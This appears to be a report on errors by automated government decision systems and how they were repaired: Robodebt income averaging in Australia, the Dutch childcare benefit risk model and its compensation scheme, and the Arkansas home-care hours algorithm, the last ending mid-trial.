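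Averaging does little harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses his job and claims a benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100.

His employer tells the tax office that he earned A$26,000 in the year. The software divides this by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight, and someone earning that much should receive only A$100 in benefit. It calculates that the agency overpaid him by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when he was out of work, and he gets a bill for A$5,850, though he owes nothing. His own reports and the tax office's total are both accurate, but his entitlement depends on what he earned in each fortnight, which nobody can work out from an annual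 total.

Robodebt used data matching and simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. In the full *Prygodicz* ruling, Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the settlement, wrote that the flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Michigan's MiDAS system had the same flaw in how it handled quarterly earnings. Robodebt's software performed the calculation its designers wanted, so responsibility lies with the people who chose that calculation and kept using it. Automation mainly increased the number of debts, since officers who had to obtain payslips for each case could hardly have raised so many.

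### Losing cases without changing the rule

People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members repeatedly held that averaging income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these decisions. It accepted them for the individuals concerned and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions in social security cases, and they did not bind the agency in other cases. An appeal could have produced a public ruling that was harder to ignore.

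*The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on Australian social services, argues that tribunal review failed because the government "gamed it". It reports that tribunals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. Applied to 433,000 people, that is a little over 200. The agency's debt calculations came as printouts full of acronyms that most recipients could not follow. Its own reviewers tended to look for basic mistakes, such as an error about whether someone had a partner, instead of checking the arithmetic. Tribunal members could understand the printouts, but they only saw the cases of people with the knowledge and persistence to get that far.

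A court case had a better chance of changing the rule, but the government could avoid a ruling by cancelling the claimant's debt. Early in 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Officials recalculated it as zero, and the government then argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Deanna Amato brought another case that year, after the government seized her tax refund to pay a debt calculated by averaging her income. On 27 November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the court declared with the government's consent that the decision about her debt was invalid because averaged income was not enough evidence for it. The week before, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

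*Amato* concerned one person's debt, but its reasoning applied to all debts that rested only on averaging. By then the scheme had run for more than four years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. As in Michigan, people with the power to stop the scheme knew about the objections and did not act on them.

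### Refunds and two settlements

The government announced refunds in May 2020 and paid most of them late that year. The repairs since then have come in several overlapping stages:

| Stage | Date | People | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds of collected money | Mostly late 2020 | About 381,000 | About A$751 million |
| Cancellation of averaged debts | Promised from 2020; court declarations in June 2021 | About 433,000 | At least A$1.763 billion, including the refunded debts |
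| First settlement | Approved June 2021, paid September 2022 | About 394,000 eligible | A$112 million, including legal costs |
| Second settlement | Approved June 2026, payments due from October 2026 | About 125,000 registered | A$475 million in compensation, before deductions |

The refunds were unusually complete, with A$707.9 million already returned when the parties reached the first settlement. Every debt based only on averaging had the same legal defect, so the government could cancel these debts in bulk without working out what each person had earned. Some of these people had probably been overpaid but got their repayments back too, because the government had no evidence to distinguish them from people who owed nothing.

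The 2021 settlement mostly compensated people for the time they had been without their money. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that each eligible person received simple interest for every day, plus a share of the remaining fund in proportion to that interest. After A$8.4 million in court-approved legal costs, and before further administrative costs, the fund averaged about A$260 per eligible person. Murphy thought that the claims for distress were weak and that little evidence showed officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, writing that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

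The Royal Commission made that view harder to hold. It began in August 2022 and uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. They supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. To prove it, a claimant must show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew of or recklessly ignored the likely harm. In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked the court for permission to appeal against the first settlement. The government agreed to a new settlement in July 2025 after mediation.

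The second settlement could cover much more than lost interest, largely because of what the inquiry had revealed about officials' knowledge. Without the royal commission, people might never have received more than their refund and the first payment. The government still admitted no liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). But Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" when announcing the agreement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

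Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. Besides the A$475 million in compensation, the government will pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the scheme. About 125,000 people had registered by then, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for claimants if the government took money they did not owe. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the averaged debt caused some other loss. Individual assessment can bring more, but takes longer and requires evidence. A claimant may recover further financial losses and receive up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric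 illness. There is no cap on aggravated damages, which compensate people for harm made worse by the way the government treated them.

This arrangement trades accuracy against speed, a choice the Netherlands also faced when it compensated families after its childcare benefits scandal. The Royal Commission had not recommended a compensation scheme, partly because people's circumstances varied so much, and suggested that raising benefit rates would be a better use of the money. If the settlement's administration costs reach their A$60 million limit, they will come to about A$480 for each registered person.

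The amount available for claimants is also unsettled. Omni Bridgeway, which funded the second case, asked for a commission of A$71.25 million from the compensation. Beach allowed A$35 million, which would leave about A$440 million, or an average of roughly A$3,500 per registered person. Caulfield (2026) reported in August that the company was appealing.

### Keeping and receiving the 2026 payments

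Compensation can leave recipients no better off if the state counts it as income and cuts their benefits. To prevent this, the Australian parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill on 17 September 2026, and it received royal assent the next day. According to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site, the bill exempts the payments from the income tests for social security and veterans' benefits. The bill also stops the government from recovering money under rules that normally apply to people who receive compensation.

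The summary does not mention an income tax exemption. The Australian Government's *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* promised one, but proposed to legislate for it by the end of June 2027. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* nevertheless tells people they will not have to pay tax on the payment. It also tells those on income support to report changes in their bank balances and assets, so someone who saves the payment may need to check whether it affects their benefit.

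As of 21 October 2026, Services Australia expected to make the fixed payments between that month and March 2027, but it is unclear whether any claimant had received money by early December. The agency expected to start making individually assessed payments in mid-2028. Beach accepted an estimate that the last individual claims would be paid by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

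### What repayment left undone

Suppose the man with the false A$5,850 debt paid it in 2017. He probably got the full sum back in late 2020 and some interest in September 2022, which partly compensated him for going without the money. If he had missed rent in 2017 or taken out an expensive loan to pay the debt, neither payment covered those losses. The 2026 settlement allows him to claim for them, but he needs evidence of what happened nine years earlier. One objector to the settlement pointed out that people in severe hardship often could not afford the medical help that would have given them such evidence.

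SBS News reported that some people went without food because of the scheme, and a refund years later could not undo that. The Royal Commission found that abandoning or drastically revising the scheme at the start of 2017 would have averted an enormous amount of hardship and misery. Refunds made within days could also have prevented much of that hardship, but by 2020 most of it had already happened.

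People were distressed whether or not the government had collected money from them. In 2021 objectors told the court about their anxiety, shame and hurt at being wrongly branded "welfare cheats". The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme had made many people feel like criminals. It attributed this partly to ministers, who often spoke of innocent mistakes and fraud together without trying to distinguish them. Cancelling a debt did not undo the years a person had spent accused, and the government paid nothing for distress before the 2026 settlement.

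The deaths cannot be undone. Beach wrote that many documented deaths had a connection with a robodebt. The Royal Commission heard from mothers who had lost sons to suicide and was confident that theirs were not the only cases. A suicide seldom has a single identifiable cause, and the 2026 settlement requires only that the debt "materially contributed" to the death. In the petition *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, one mother says officials waived her son's debt after she reported his death, so the decision was completely reversed but too late to help him.

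Lost trust is harder to measure. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, minister for human services from February 2016, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage criticism. People who saw this had reason to fear complaining, and an agency that depends on complaints to find its errors will then find fewer of them. *The Automated Welfare State* treats restoring trust as the foundation for any safer use of automation in social services, but refunds and settlement payments alone can't be expected to restore it.

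SBS News put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes about A$1 billion that the government claimed but never collected. Refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, more than half of which was the recipients' own money. Officials had expected the wider budget package, mostly the income matching, to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

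### The people who received no settlement money

About 648,000 people belonged to the class action in 2021, and about 254,000 of them received no money from the first settlement. Of these, around 52,000 had averaged debts that the government had never collected. They benefited from the cancellation of those debts, but Murphy saw no financial loss to compensate. Officials had calculated the debts of the other 202,000 or so from payslips, bank statements and other information those people had supplied. This second group had to give up any right to bring similar claims in future and received nothing in return.

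The 2026 settlement covered more people. It admitted people with uncollected debts if they could prove another loss, and people whose debts officials had first calculated by averaging and later recalculated. Relatives and others close to someone who died can also claim, but only if the debt materially contributed to the death and the death contributed to a recognised psychiatric illness in the claimant. Beach also readmitted 531 people who had left the earlier case.

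People who received a Robodebt notice, sent in accurate income information and then got a debt based only on that information still receive nothing. This is financially defensible, since officials had evidence of what they earned and many presumably did owe the debt. It is a less satisfying answer to one objector, who wrote that these people had suffered pain and anguish too. But a lawful letter about a genuine overpayment can also cause distress, and the court would have had to find a way to separate that from the distress Robodebt caused.

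Many others get nothing because they did not register. The first settlement did not require people to register for compensation, and one objector warned that vulnerable people might not realise that the new one did. The deadline was 6 March 2026, with late registrations accepted until 15 May. Beach estimated that about 34.4% had registered. He acknowledged that many group members probably struggle with bureaucracy, but accepted the requirement because the new settlement was more complex. Any compensation left over goes back to the government, so the government can pay less when people don't register.

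### What officials could have known in 2015

Officials had plenty of evidence they could have used in a reversibility assessment before July 2015. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not be consistent with it. A separate policy paper warned that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. Officials also knew that many recipients had irregular work and little money, and that the agency could deduct a debt from someone's benefit long before a tribunal heard an appeal.

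Officials could have measured how often averaging failed by running the calculation on a sample of old files in which officers had already obtained payslips, then comparing the results. The comparison would have immediately shown the error in a case like that of the man in the example, who had a calculated debt of A$5,850 but owed nothing. Officials could then have estimated how many people would lose money they did not owe, how many would appeal, and how long the rest would wait for a refund.

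These facts suggest a fairly simple safeguard. Software could have found discrepancies between tax records and reported income, but an official would have needed evidence of fortnightly earnings before raising a debt, and collection would have stopped while the person disputed it. This would have reduced the expected savings, since obtaining payslips takes staff time, but much of those savings depended on debts that the government had no right to collect.

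An assessment that considered only money could have concluded that Robodebt was reversible, because the agency kept records of what it collected, the government had ample funds, and each refund was a simple bank transfer. To identify the harm that refunds could not undo, officials would have had to ask what people with no savings do when they receive a bill for several thousand dollars, such as skipping meals or leaving rent unpaid.

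Even a good assessment of this kind could have missed the central problem. People assessing what happens when a decision is wrong normally assume that the agency has the power to make it. If the sample had shown that averaging gave the wrong amount in 30% of cases, officials might have tried to reduce that rate. But every debt that rested solely on averaging was legally invalid, even when the person had been overpaid. Having an official approve the averaged figure would not have fixed this, because the official would have had no better evidence than the software. An agency therefore has to establish that a decision is lawful before considering how easily it could be reversed.

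The assessment would also have needed an honest description of the scheme. In February 2015 officials told ministers in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It also said the new approach would not change how officials assessed income, which the Royal Commission found was false, and it did not mention averaging. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal position had changed. Morrison rejected the findings against him. Officials who left averaging out of a Cabinet proposal could have left it out of an impact assessment too.

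Publishing the calculation would have made that omission harder. The Royal Commission recommended that people outside government be able to examine the rules behind automated decisions, and that agencies explain them in plain language. The legal framework it recommended is still not law, according to the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026). Her Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill would require agencies to disclose where they use such systems, require human oversight of high-risk decisions, and give people a right to fast review. Disclosure would have been especially useful in 2015, because people who had worked irregular shifts could have explained that dividing a year's pay by 26 did not show what they earned each fortnight.

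## How the Netherlands is compensating families in the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, or made them repay whole years of childcare benefit over small mistakes. Australia could cancel the Robodebt debts in bulk, but the Dutch government could not resolve its cases that way. Different faults had harmed different families, so it chose to examine each case. It started in 2020 and had spent €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Most parents who wanted compensation for further losses had not yet received it by then.

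### From a risk score to a debt

Dutch parents who work or study can get a benefit towards their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, and settles the final amount after the year ends. Many corrections are routine, because a parent who earned more than expected has to pay some of it back.

From 2013 the authority used a risk-classification model to choose which applications to check. This machine-learning model was trained on past applications to identify features that tended to go with errors, and it gave each new application a score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, so the resulting decisions were AI-assisted, but they could not see why an application had scored highly.

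One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Low income could also raise an applicant's score, so the model tended to select the families least able to repay money after a mistake.

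Officials also kept a blacklist called the Fraud Signalling Facility, which named about 270,000 people. It was an ordinary database with no machine learning. Officials could add people on suspicion alone, usually without their knowledge. People on the list could face closer checks or be refused a payment plan. Other parents came under suspicion because of the childminding agency they used. In the best-known case, the authority stopped benefits for about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven.

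The repayment rule made these checks ruinous. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €15,000 a year. The benefit covers €13,000 and she must pay the other €2,000, but she can prove she paid only €1,800. A proportionate rule would reclaim about €173. The tax authority read the law as entitling her to nothing unless she had paid her full share, so it reclaimed all €13,000. If this happened three years in a row, she owed €39,000.

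She could normally ask for a repayment plan based on what she could afford. But officials could attribute a debt to "intent or gross negligence", and parents with this label could not get such a plan. €39,000 spread over two years comes to €1,625 a month.

The model therefore unfairly influenced which parents were checked, but the authority's reading of the law determined how much they owed, and the label made collection harsh. If the authority had picked parents at random and kept the same rule, it would have ruined other families instead. Under a proportionate rule, the mother in the example would have owed €173 and would probably have kept her home. Her selection might still have been discriminatory, which is a harm in itself.

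Appeals did little to expose the problem. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Dutch parents mostly lost their appeals, unlike in Australia, where tribunals kept ruling against the government. An agency that estimated its error rate from successful appeals would have concluded that the system was fairly accurate.

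In 2017 the national ombudsman also criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Her superiors did not follow her advice. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the compensation scheme.

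### Lost jobs, homes and children

A parent who lost childcare benefit might be unable to pay the nursery and, without childcare, might have to stop working. The family then had less income just as the tax authority started collecting repayments. The authority could also withhold other benefits, which left less for rent, and other creditors added charges when bills went unpaid.

By early 2026, the compensation scheme had paid off private arrears for 15,502 parents, at an average of €13,921 each, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament. It had also helped wind up 18 personal or business bankruptcies. Another 242 parents had used an emergency procedure to stop an eviction or a seizure of their property, so some families were still close to losing their homes after the government had promised to help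 them.

Palmen (2026) reported to parliament in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* that by the end of 2025 the scheme had paid €10,000 each to 5,261 former partners of affected parents. The payments show that these couples separated, but not that the debts were the reason.

The most serious claim is that the debts led to children being taken into care. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, first counted 1,115 children of affected parents whom the authorities placed outside the home between 2015 and 2020. Later counts passed 2,000, partly because the government recognised more parents as affected. The counts alone do not show how many placements the debts caused. Some families already had contact with child protection services, and judges order placements because of the child's situation rather than the parents' debts.

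In November 2022 the office compared affected families with similar unaffected ones. Affected families faced child protection measures more often than the average family, but the office found no sign that they faced them more often than the similar families did. This is decent evidence against a large average effect. It is weaker than the American research on evictions, which relied on the random assignment of judges, because two families with the same recorded income and household type may still differ in unrecorded ways. The comparison could also miss a smaller effect. If the debts had caused one in ten of the affected families' placements, their placement rate would have been only about 11% higher than that of the similar families.

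The statistics therefore cannot show whether the debt was decisive in a particular family's case. Even if the government accepts that the debt contributed to a child's placement, it cannot easily reverse the placement. A child who has spent six years with foster parents may have bonded with them, and a judge has to consider what is best for the child now.

### The steps of the compensation scheme

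Parents had to apply by the end of 2023. A recovery agency set up for the purpose then did a quick check, called the first test, for signs that the parent was a victim. Parents who passed received €30,000. The government had promised this flat payment, known as the Catshuis arrangement after the prime minister's official residence, in December 2020.

In the full assessment that followed, a case handler went through the authority's systems year by year, listened to the parent's account, explained what had happened and apologised if the parent was a victim. The award included 25% of the amount the parent had lost, for material damage, and €500 in distress compensation for every half-year between the first bad news about the benefit and the assessment decision. The minimum award was €30,000.

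A father who wrongly had to repay €10,000, and whose case ran for ten years, would get back the €10,000, plus €2,500 for material damage and €10,000 for distress, leaving out interest and legal costs. This comes to €22,500, so he would receive the minimum of €30,000 instead. Compensation for distress accumulated until the agency had decided, so its delays increased the calculated amount.

The agency took years to build up enough capacity to assess the people who applied:

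| Date | Applications so far | Full assessments finished | Full-time staff, nearest January |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 31,325 | 1,607 | 420 |
| December 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 | 1,092 |
| December 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 | 1,460 |
| December 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 | 2,122 |
| December 2024 | 69,251 | 57,479 | 2,320 |
| December 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 | 1,562 |

The finished cases include 9,062 people who chose not to have a full assessment. By the end of 2025 the agency had recognised 43,753 applicants (about 63%) as victims. They had received about €40,400 on average, although roughly 60% got no more than the flat €30,000.

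Parents also received debt relief so that they would not have to spend their compensation on old arrears. Public bodies cancelled about €1.06 billion in debts from before 2021. The scheme paid another €215.8 million to private creditors, covering overdue payments but not the rest of a loan. It did not take over informal debts, such as money borrowed from a relative, because officials thought it too hard to separate the arrears from the original loan. Parents could still claim for the losses that had forced them to borrow.

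Children received a letter of recognition and a payment of up to €10,000, depending on their age. By the end of 2025 the agency had paid 115,368 children an average of about €7,000. Municipalities also help families with housing, work, health, finances and family life. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that the government sent parliament a bill in October 2026 to clarify the steps and time limits for this help.

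Compensation is harder to arrange for parents who have left the country. A support team helps about 1,700 of them in 45 countries. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament, acknowledges that foreign creditors do not have to pause collection and that a foreign government may count the compensation as wealth and stop a parent's benefits. Australia could pass a law to protect its payments from its own income tests, but the Netherlands cannot change the rules in Belgium, where half of these parents live.

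### Claims for actual damage

A parent whose losses exceeded the first award of €30,000, such as one who had lost a house or ten years of wages, could claim the rest after the full assessment. Until recently, the main route was through the Commission for Actual Damage, which examined the evidence and advised the agency on how much to pay. It had given only 1,403 opinions by the end of 2025.

Another route is through a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien of the Netherlands and known by its Dutch initials, SGH. Parents tell the foundation their story, it calculates the damage, and the parent and the state sign a settlement. A third option is MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), a government website that opened in December 2025, where parents enter their losses themselves. SGH and MijnHerstel now use the same list of fixed amounts for different kinds of loss.

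The ministry planned to start calculating compensation individually in the summer of 2026 for losses well above those amounts, such as those from a failed business. An earlier negotiated route for complicated cases had produced 182 settlements by the start of that year, averaging about €100,000, with a median of about €74,500.

Settlements through SGH averaged about €73,000 at one point, while the commission's awards averaged about €26,000. The government said this was because the two groups of claimants differed and the two compensation routes approached causation differently. Both explanations are plausible, but the second means that two parents with the same losses could have received quite different sums.

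### Why individual repair was so slow

Before it could compensate anyone accurately, the agency had to reconstruct what officials had done up to about fifteen years earlier. The relevant papers could run from a few dozen pages to over a thousand, and staff had to black out details about other people before releasing them. This took an average of 91 days in 2025 and 45 days in early 2026. Parents could at first request a "personal file" containing nearly everything the authority held on all their benefits. These files took so long to compile that most requests sat in a queue. In 2025, an advisory committee chaired by Chris van Dam recommended abandoning the files.

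Some records also left doubt about what had happened. If the agency found no sign that officials had labelled a parent's debt as intent or gross negligence, the parent could ask for another search. The search worked best if the parent could name the year and the benefit and explain why there might be more to find, which would be hard for someone who had never seen the label.

Having to prove causation added to the delay. In an individual calculation, a parent has to make it plausible that the benefit debt led to the loss, and show how large the loss was. A hairdresser, for example, might have closed her salon in 2014, a year after the authority demanded €20,000. Her accounts may show that customers were already leaving. She may also have used the salon's money to pay the demand, or missed work because she had no childcare. To reach the right figure, an assessor has to separate these causes,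 and ten years later both the assessor and the hairdresser may lack the necessary documents.

The commission could not have examined all the waiting parents' cases this way in a reasonable time. It gave about 550 opinions in 2025, and about 9,000 parents were waiting, so clearing the queue at that rate would have taken about sixteen years. The ministry estimated another ten to twenty years. It therefore asked the waiting parents to choose between SGH and MijnHerstel, and said it would in principle send those who had not chosen by September 2026 to MijnHerstel.

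Hiring more people helped, but less than the government expected. The agency increased its staff more than fivefold in four years. It also tried using a private company to handle objections, but dropped this in 2025 after computer problems and difficult handovers cancelled out any gain in speed. SGH had a budget for 14,000 settlements in 2025 but signed about 1,300. The ministry blamed the shortfall partly on fewer parents entering the route than forecast.

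Palmen reported that a large share of affected parents could not get through the compensation process alone, often because of mental health problems, low literacy, poor digital skills or difficulty with Dutch.

By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it had missed the date in 14,083 of those cases. It had paid more than €59 million in penalties for lateness. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. They were unlikely to speed up decisions if the agency lacked the staff and files to decide sooner, and handling some 50,000 notices of lateness must also have taken staff time.

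Checking applications less thoroughly to save time led to mistakes. The first test wrongly rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted. They make up about a third of all recognised victims, and they had to wait for the slower procedure to get their €30,000. Another 5,286 people withdrew after failing the first test. Some of them may have given up, but these figures don't show how many were victims.

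Parents had filed nearly 14,000 objections to the agency's full assessments by the end of 2025. Across this and the other schemes, the agency agreed wholly or partly with the parent in 37% of its formal decisions on objections. Almost half of all completed objections ended without a formal decision, often because they were settled or withdrawn. Another 8,703 were still open. The law allows at most 18 weeks to decide an objection when an advisory committee is involved, but the committee's part alone took an average of 21 weeks after it had a complete file.

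### Cost and timing in late 2026

In 2020 the government set aside about half a billion euros for compensation. By March 2026 the budget had grown to about €11.3 billion, and in October NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* put it at nearly €12 billion. The government had spent €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which about €1.7 billion went to parents through the first awards, the flat payment and full assessment. The rest went on debts, children, former partners, further damage, support and administration. The government expected to spend about a quarter of the remaining budget, from 2026 onward, on running the schemes.

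Nearly all the full assessments are finished, so the remaining work is mainly objections and claims for further damage. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed for further damage, and the ministry expected about 26,000 in total. Only 3,348 had received such compensation by the end of 2025. MijnHerstel had dealt with just over 500 parents by July 2026, of whom about 75 had signed a settlement.

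SGH was closing about 300 claims a month in September and needed to close at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Over the remaining fifteen months, it would close about 4,500 claims at the first rate and about 10,000 at the second. Palmen set up a taskforce to speed up the work and warned that further delay would be disastrous, as Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported. Parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claim, according to a newspaper report quoted in Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

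By October the government was expected to miss the 2027 target. Palmen told parliament that each extra year would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Members suggested handling the simpler cases first, and she said this was already happening.

### Flat payments or individual awards

A flat payment can reach people quickly because officials only have to decide whether someone is a victim, not how much they lost. It also spares claimants from having to justify themselves again to the government that had disbelieved them, and it avoids a great deal of administration. Paying €30,000 to all 69,577 applicants without checks would have cost about €2.1 billion, only around €0.4 billion more than recognised victims had received in first awards by the end of 2025. In practice the cost would have been higher, because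 an unchecked offer would have attracted far more applicants and the worst-affected families would still have needed more.

The minimum payment of €30,000 bears little relation to what a family lost. A parent who had to repay €1,000 could get the same amount as one who had to repay €10,000, while someone who lost a house got far too little and had to make another claim. A generous minimum also encourages people with slight losses to apply, which leaves staff less time for the families in most trouble. The number of applicants more than doubled after April 2021, but publicity about the scandal would have brought many of them forward anyway.

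Some of the money may have gone to people who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute concerns parents whose benefits the tax authority had stopped because they supposedly had not answered its letters. The benefits agency could not prove that the tax authority had sent those letters, which could count in a parent's favour, but dispatch records exist. Palmen called the report wrong and incomplete because the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent responded.

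She is right that a dispatch record cannot settle an individual case. But she also writes that the agency never recorded non-response as a separate ground, so the government cannot show that the number of mistaken awards is small. It refuses to repeat the assessments because that would slow the scheme and frighten parents, whom it has promised not to ask for repayment. If NRC's figure of 20,000 is correct and each of these parents received €30,000, the error cost €600 million, less than a tenth of what the government had spent by the end of 2025. That is a lot of public money, but demanding it back from these families on the basis of incomplete records would closely resemble what caused the scandal.

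A flat payment saves administrative work only if it ends most cases, and the Dutch payment did not. Parents could accept €30,000 and continue to a full assessment without risking the money, and they needed the assessment to claim for further damage. Only 3,337 stopped after the flat payment. About 23,000 others completed the assessment and received no more than €30,000 in total. Among them, the assessment was worthwhile for parents whom the first test had missed, while the rest got an explanation and perhaps an apology, but no extra money.

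Fixed amounts for particular losses are a compromise between a single flat payment and a full investigation. A parent who lost a home receives a set sum without having to prove exactly what the loss was worth or rule out every other cause. The Netherlands adopted a common list of such amounts in November 2025, about five years after promising the flat payment. If it had done so at the start, it could have reserved individual calculation for the few thousand families with unusually large or complicated losses, though nobody knows how many parents would have accepted the fixed sums.

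The fastest route, MijnHerstel, can make an offer within a month. SGH takes about three times as long, but four in five parents choose it. One reason may be its settlements, which averaged more than €76,000. Parents may also want to tell their story to a person rather than enter their losses on a website run by the government that harmed them.

The payments to children are the clearest example of the flat approach, since they depend on age and not on what happened to the child. The government has argued that parents' compensation for further damage covers the whole family. But on 25 November 2026, in a case the children of one affected mother had brought themselves, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm they suffered (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). In an interim judgment, the court found that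 the state could have foreseen that years of reclaiming the benefit would harm them (Van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*).

Members of three parties questioned the government about the ruling on 3 December (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The ruling concerns a single family, and the court's reasoning may not apply to others. The government has no figures on how many children of affected parents fell behind at school or dropped out, and says such figures would not show the cause. It has recognised 122,715 children under the scheme. If many of them could bring similar claims, the government would have more cases to examine than when their parents applied.

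## Home care cut by algorithm in Arkansas

In Australia and the Netherlands, wrong decisions mainly took money, which the governments could later pay back. In Arkansas, software decided how many hours of help disabled and elderly people would get with washing, eating and getting out of bed. If the state cut someone's hours by mistake, it could restore them for the following week, but it could not go back and provide the help the person had already missed.

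### From a nurse's judgment to a formula

The help came through ARChoices, a Medicaid programme that pays carers to visit people who might otherwise need a nursing home. For about seventeen years, a registered nurse from the Arkansas Department of Human Services assessed each person and used professional discretion to set their weekly hours, according to the Supreme Court of Arkansas in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The maximum was 56 hours a week.

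In January 2016 the department started using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which set a person's hours in three steps:

1. A nurse worked through a 286-question assessment of the person's health and abilities, and entered the answers into a computer.
2. The software scored about 60 of the answers and followed a flowchart to place the person in one of 23 groups.
3. The person received the weekly hours that the department had attached to that group, which ranged from 6 to 81.

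The nurse could not move anyone to a different group. An official still met every person, but only to collect answers, so the decision about hours was effectively automated. The software used no machine learning and applied fixed rules that fitted on about 20 printed pages. InterRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers, had designed the groups, while the department chose the hours. A cut could therefore come from a coding fault, the design of the groups or the department's budget choices, and the person whose hours were cut could not tell which.

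Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and has served as an alderman in the town of Cash. His mother gave up her job to look after him, and the programme paid for the care. In February 2016 the department cut his hours from 56 a week to 32, though his condition had not changed. The family began to consider a nursing home, which he said "would destroy my life", as Brown, Richardson and colleagues recount in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*.

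By May 2016 the change had cut hours for 47% of people and raised them for 43%, according to figures that Ledgerwood and six other claimants gave the court. The department argued that nurses' judgments had been open to favouritism and that the algorithm was more objective. Recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of favouritism. Some people may well have received too little help under the old system, but the claimants said that the cuts fell hardest on those with the greatest needs. The seven claimants' own cuts ranged from 9 to 27 hours a week and averaged 43%.

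Federal officials had also pushed the state towards a formula. They approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would allocate hours with an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. One official later wrote that the state could not let nurses use discretion to set hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. This limited the state's choices, but it does not explain why people lost so many hours at their next assessment. Brant Fries, the InterRAI president who developed the tool, said he advises states to keep existing recipients' hours the same or change them gradually, and to give staff some room to adjust the results, but that Arkansas did not listen.

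### The faults that came out at trial

Ledgerwood contacted Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas who later co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*. De Liban sued in federal court in 2016 on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman whose hours had also fallen. The lawyers did not yet know that an algorithm was involved. Nurses had told people that the computer had made the decision.

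At the trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Fries to sort Jacobs into a group by hand, using her assessment. Fries went through her answers, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The department said it would restore Jacobs's hours.

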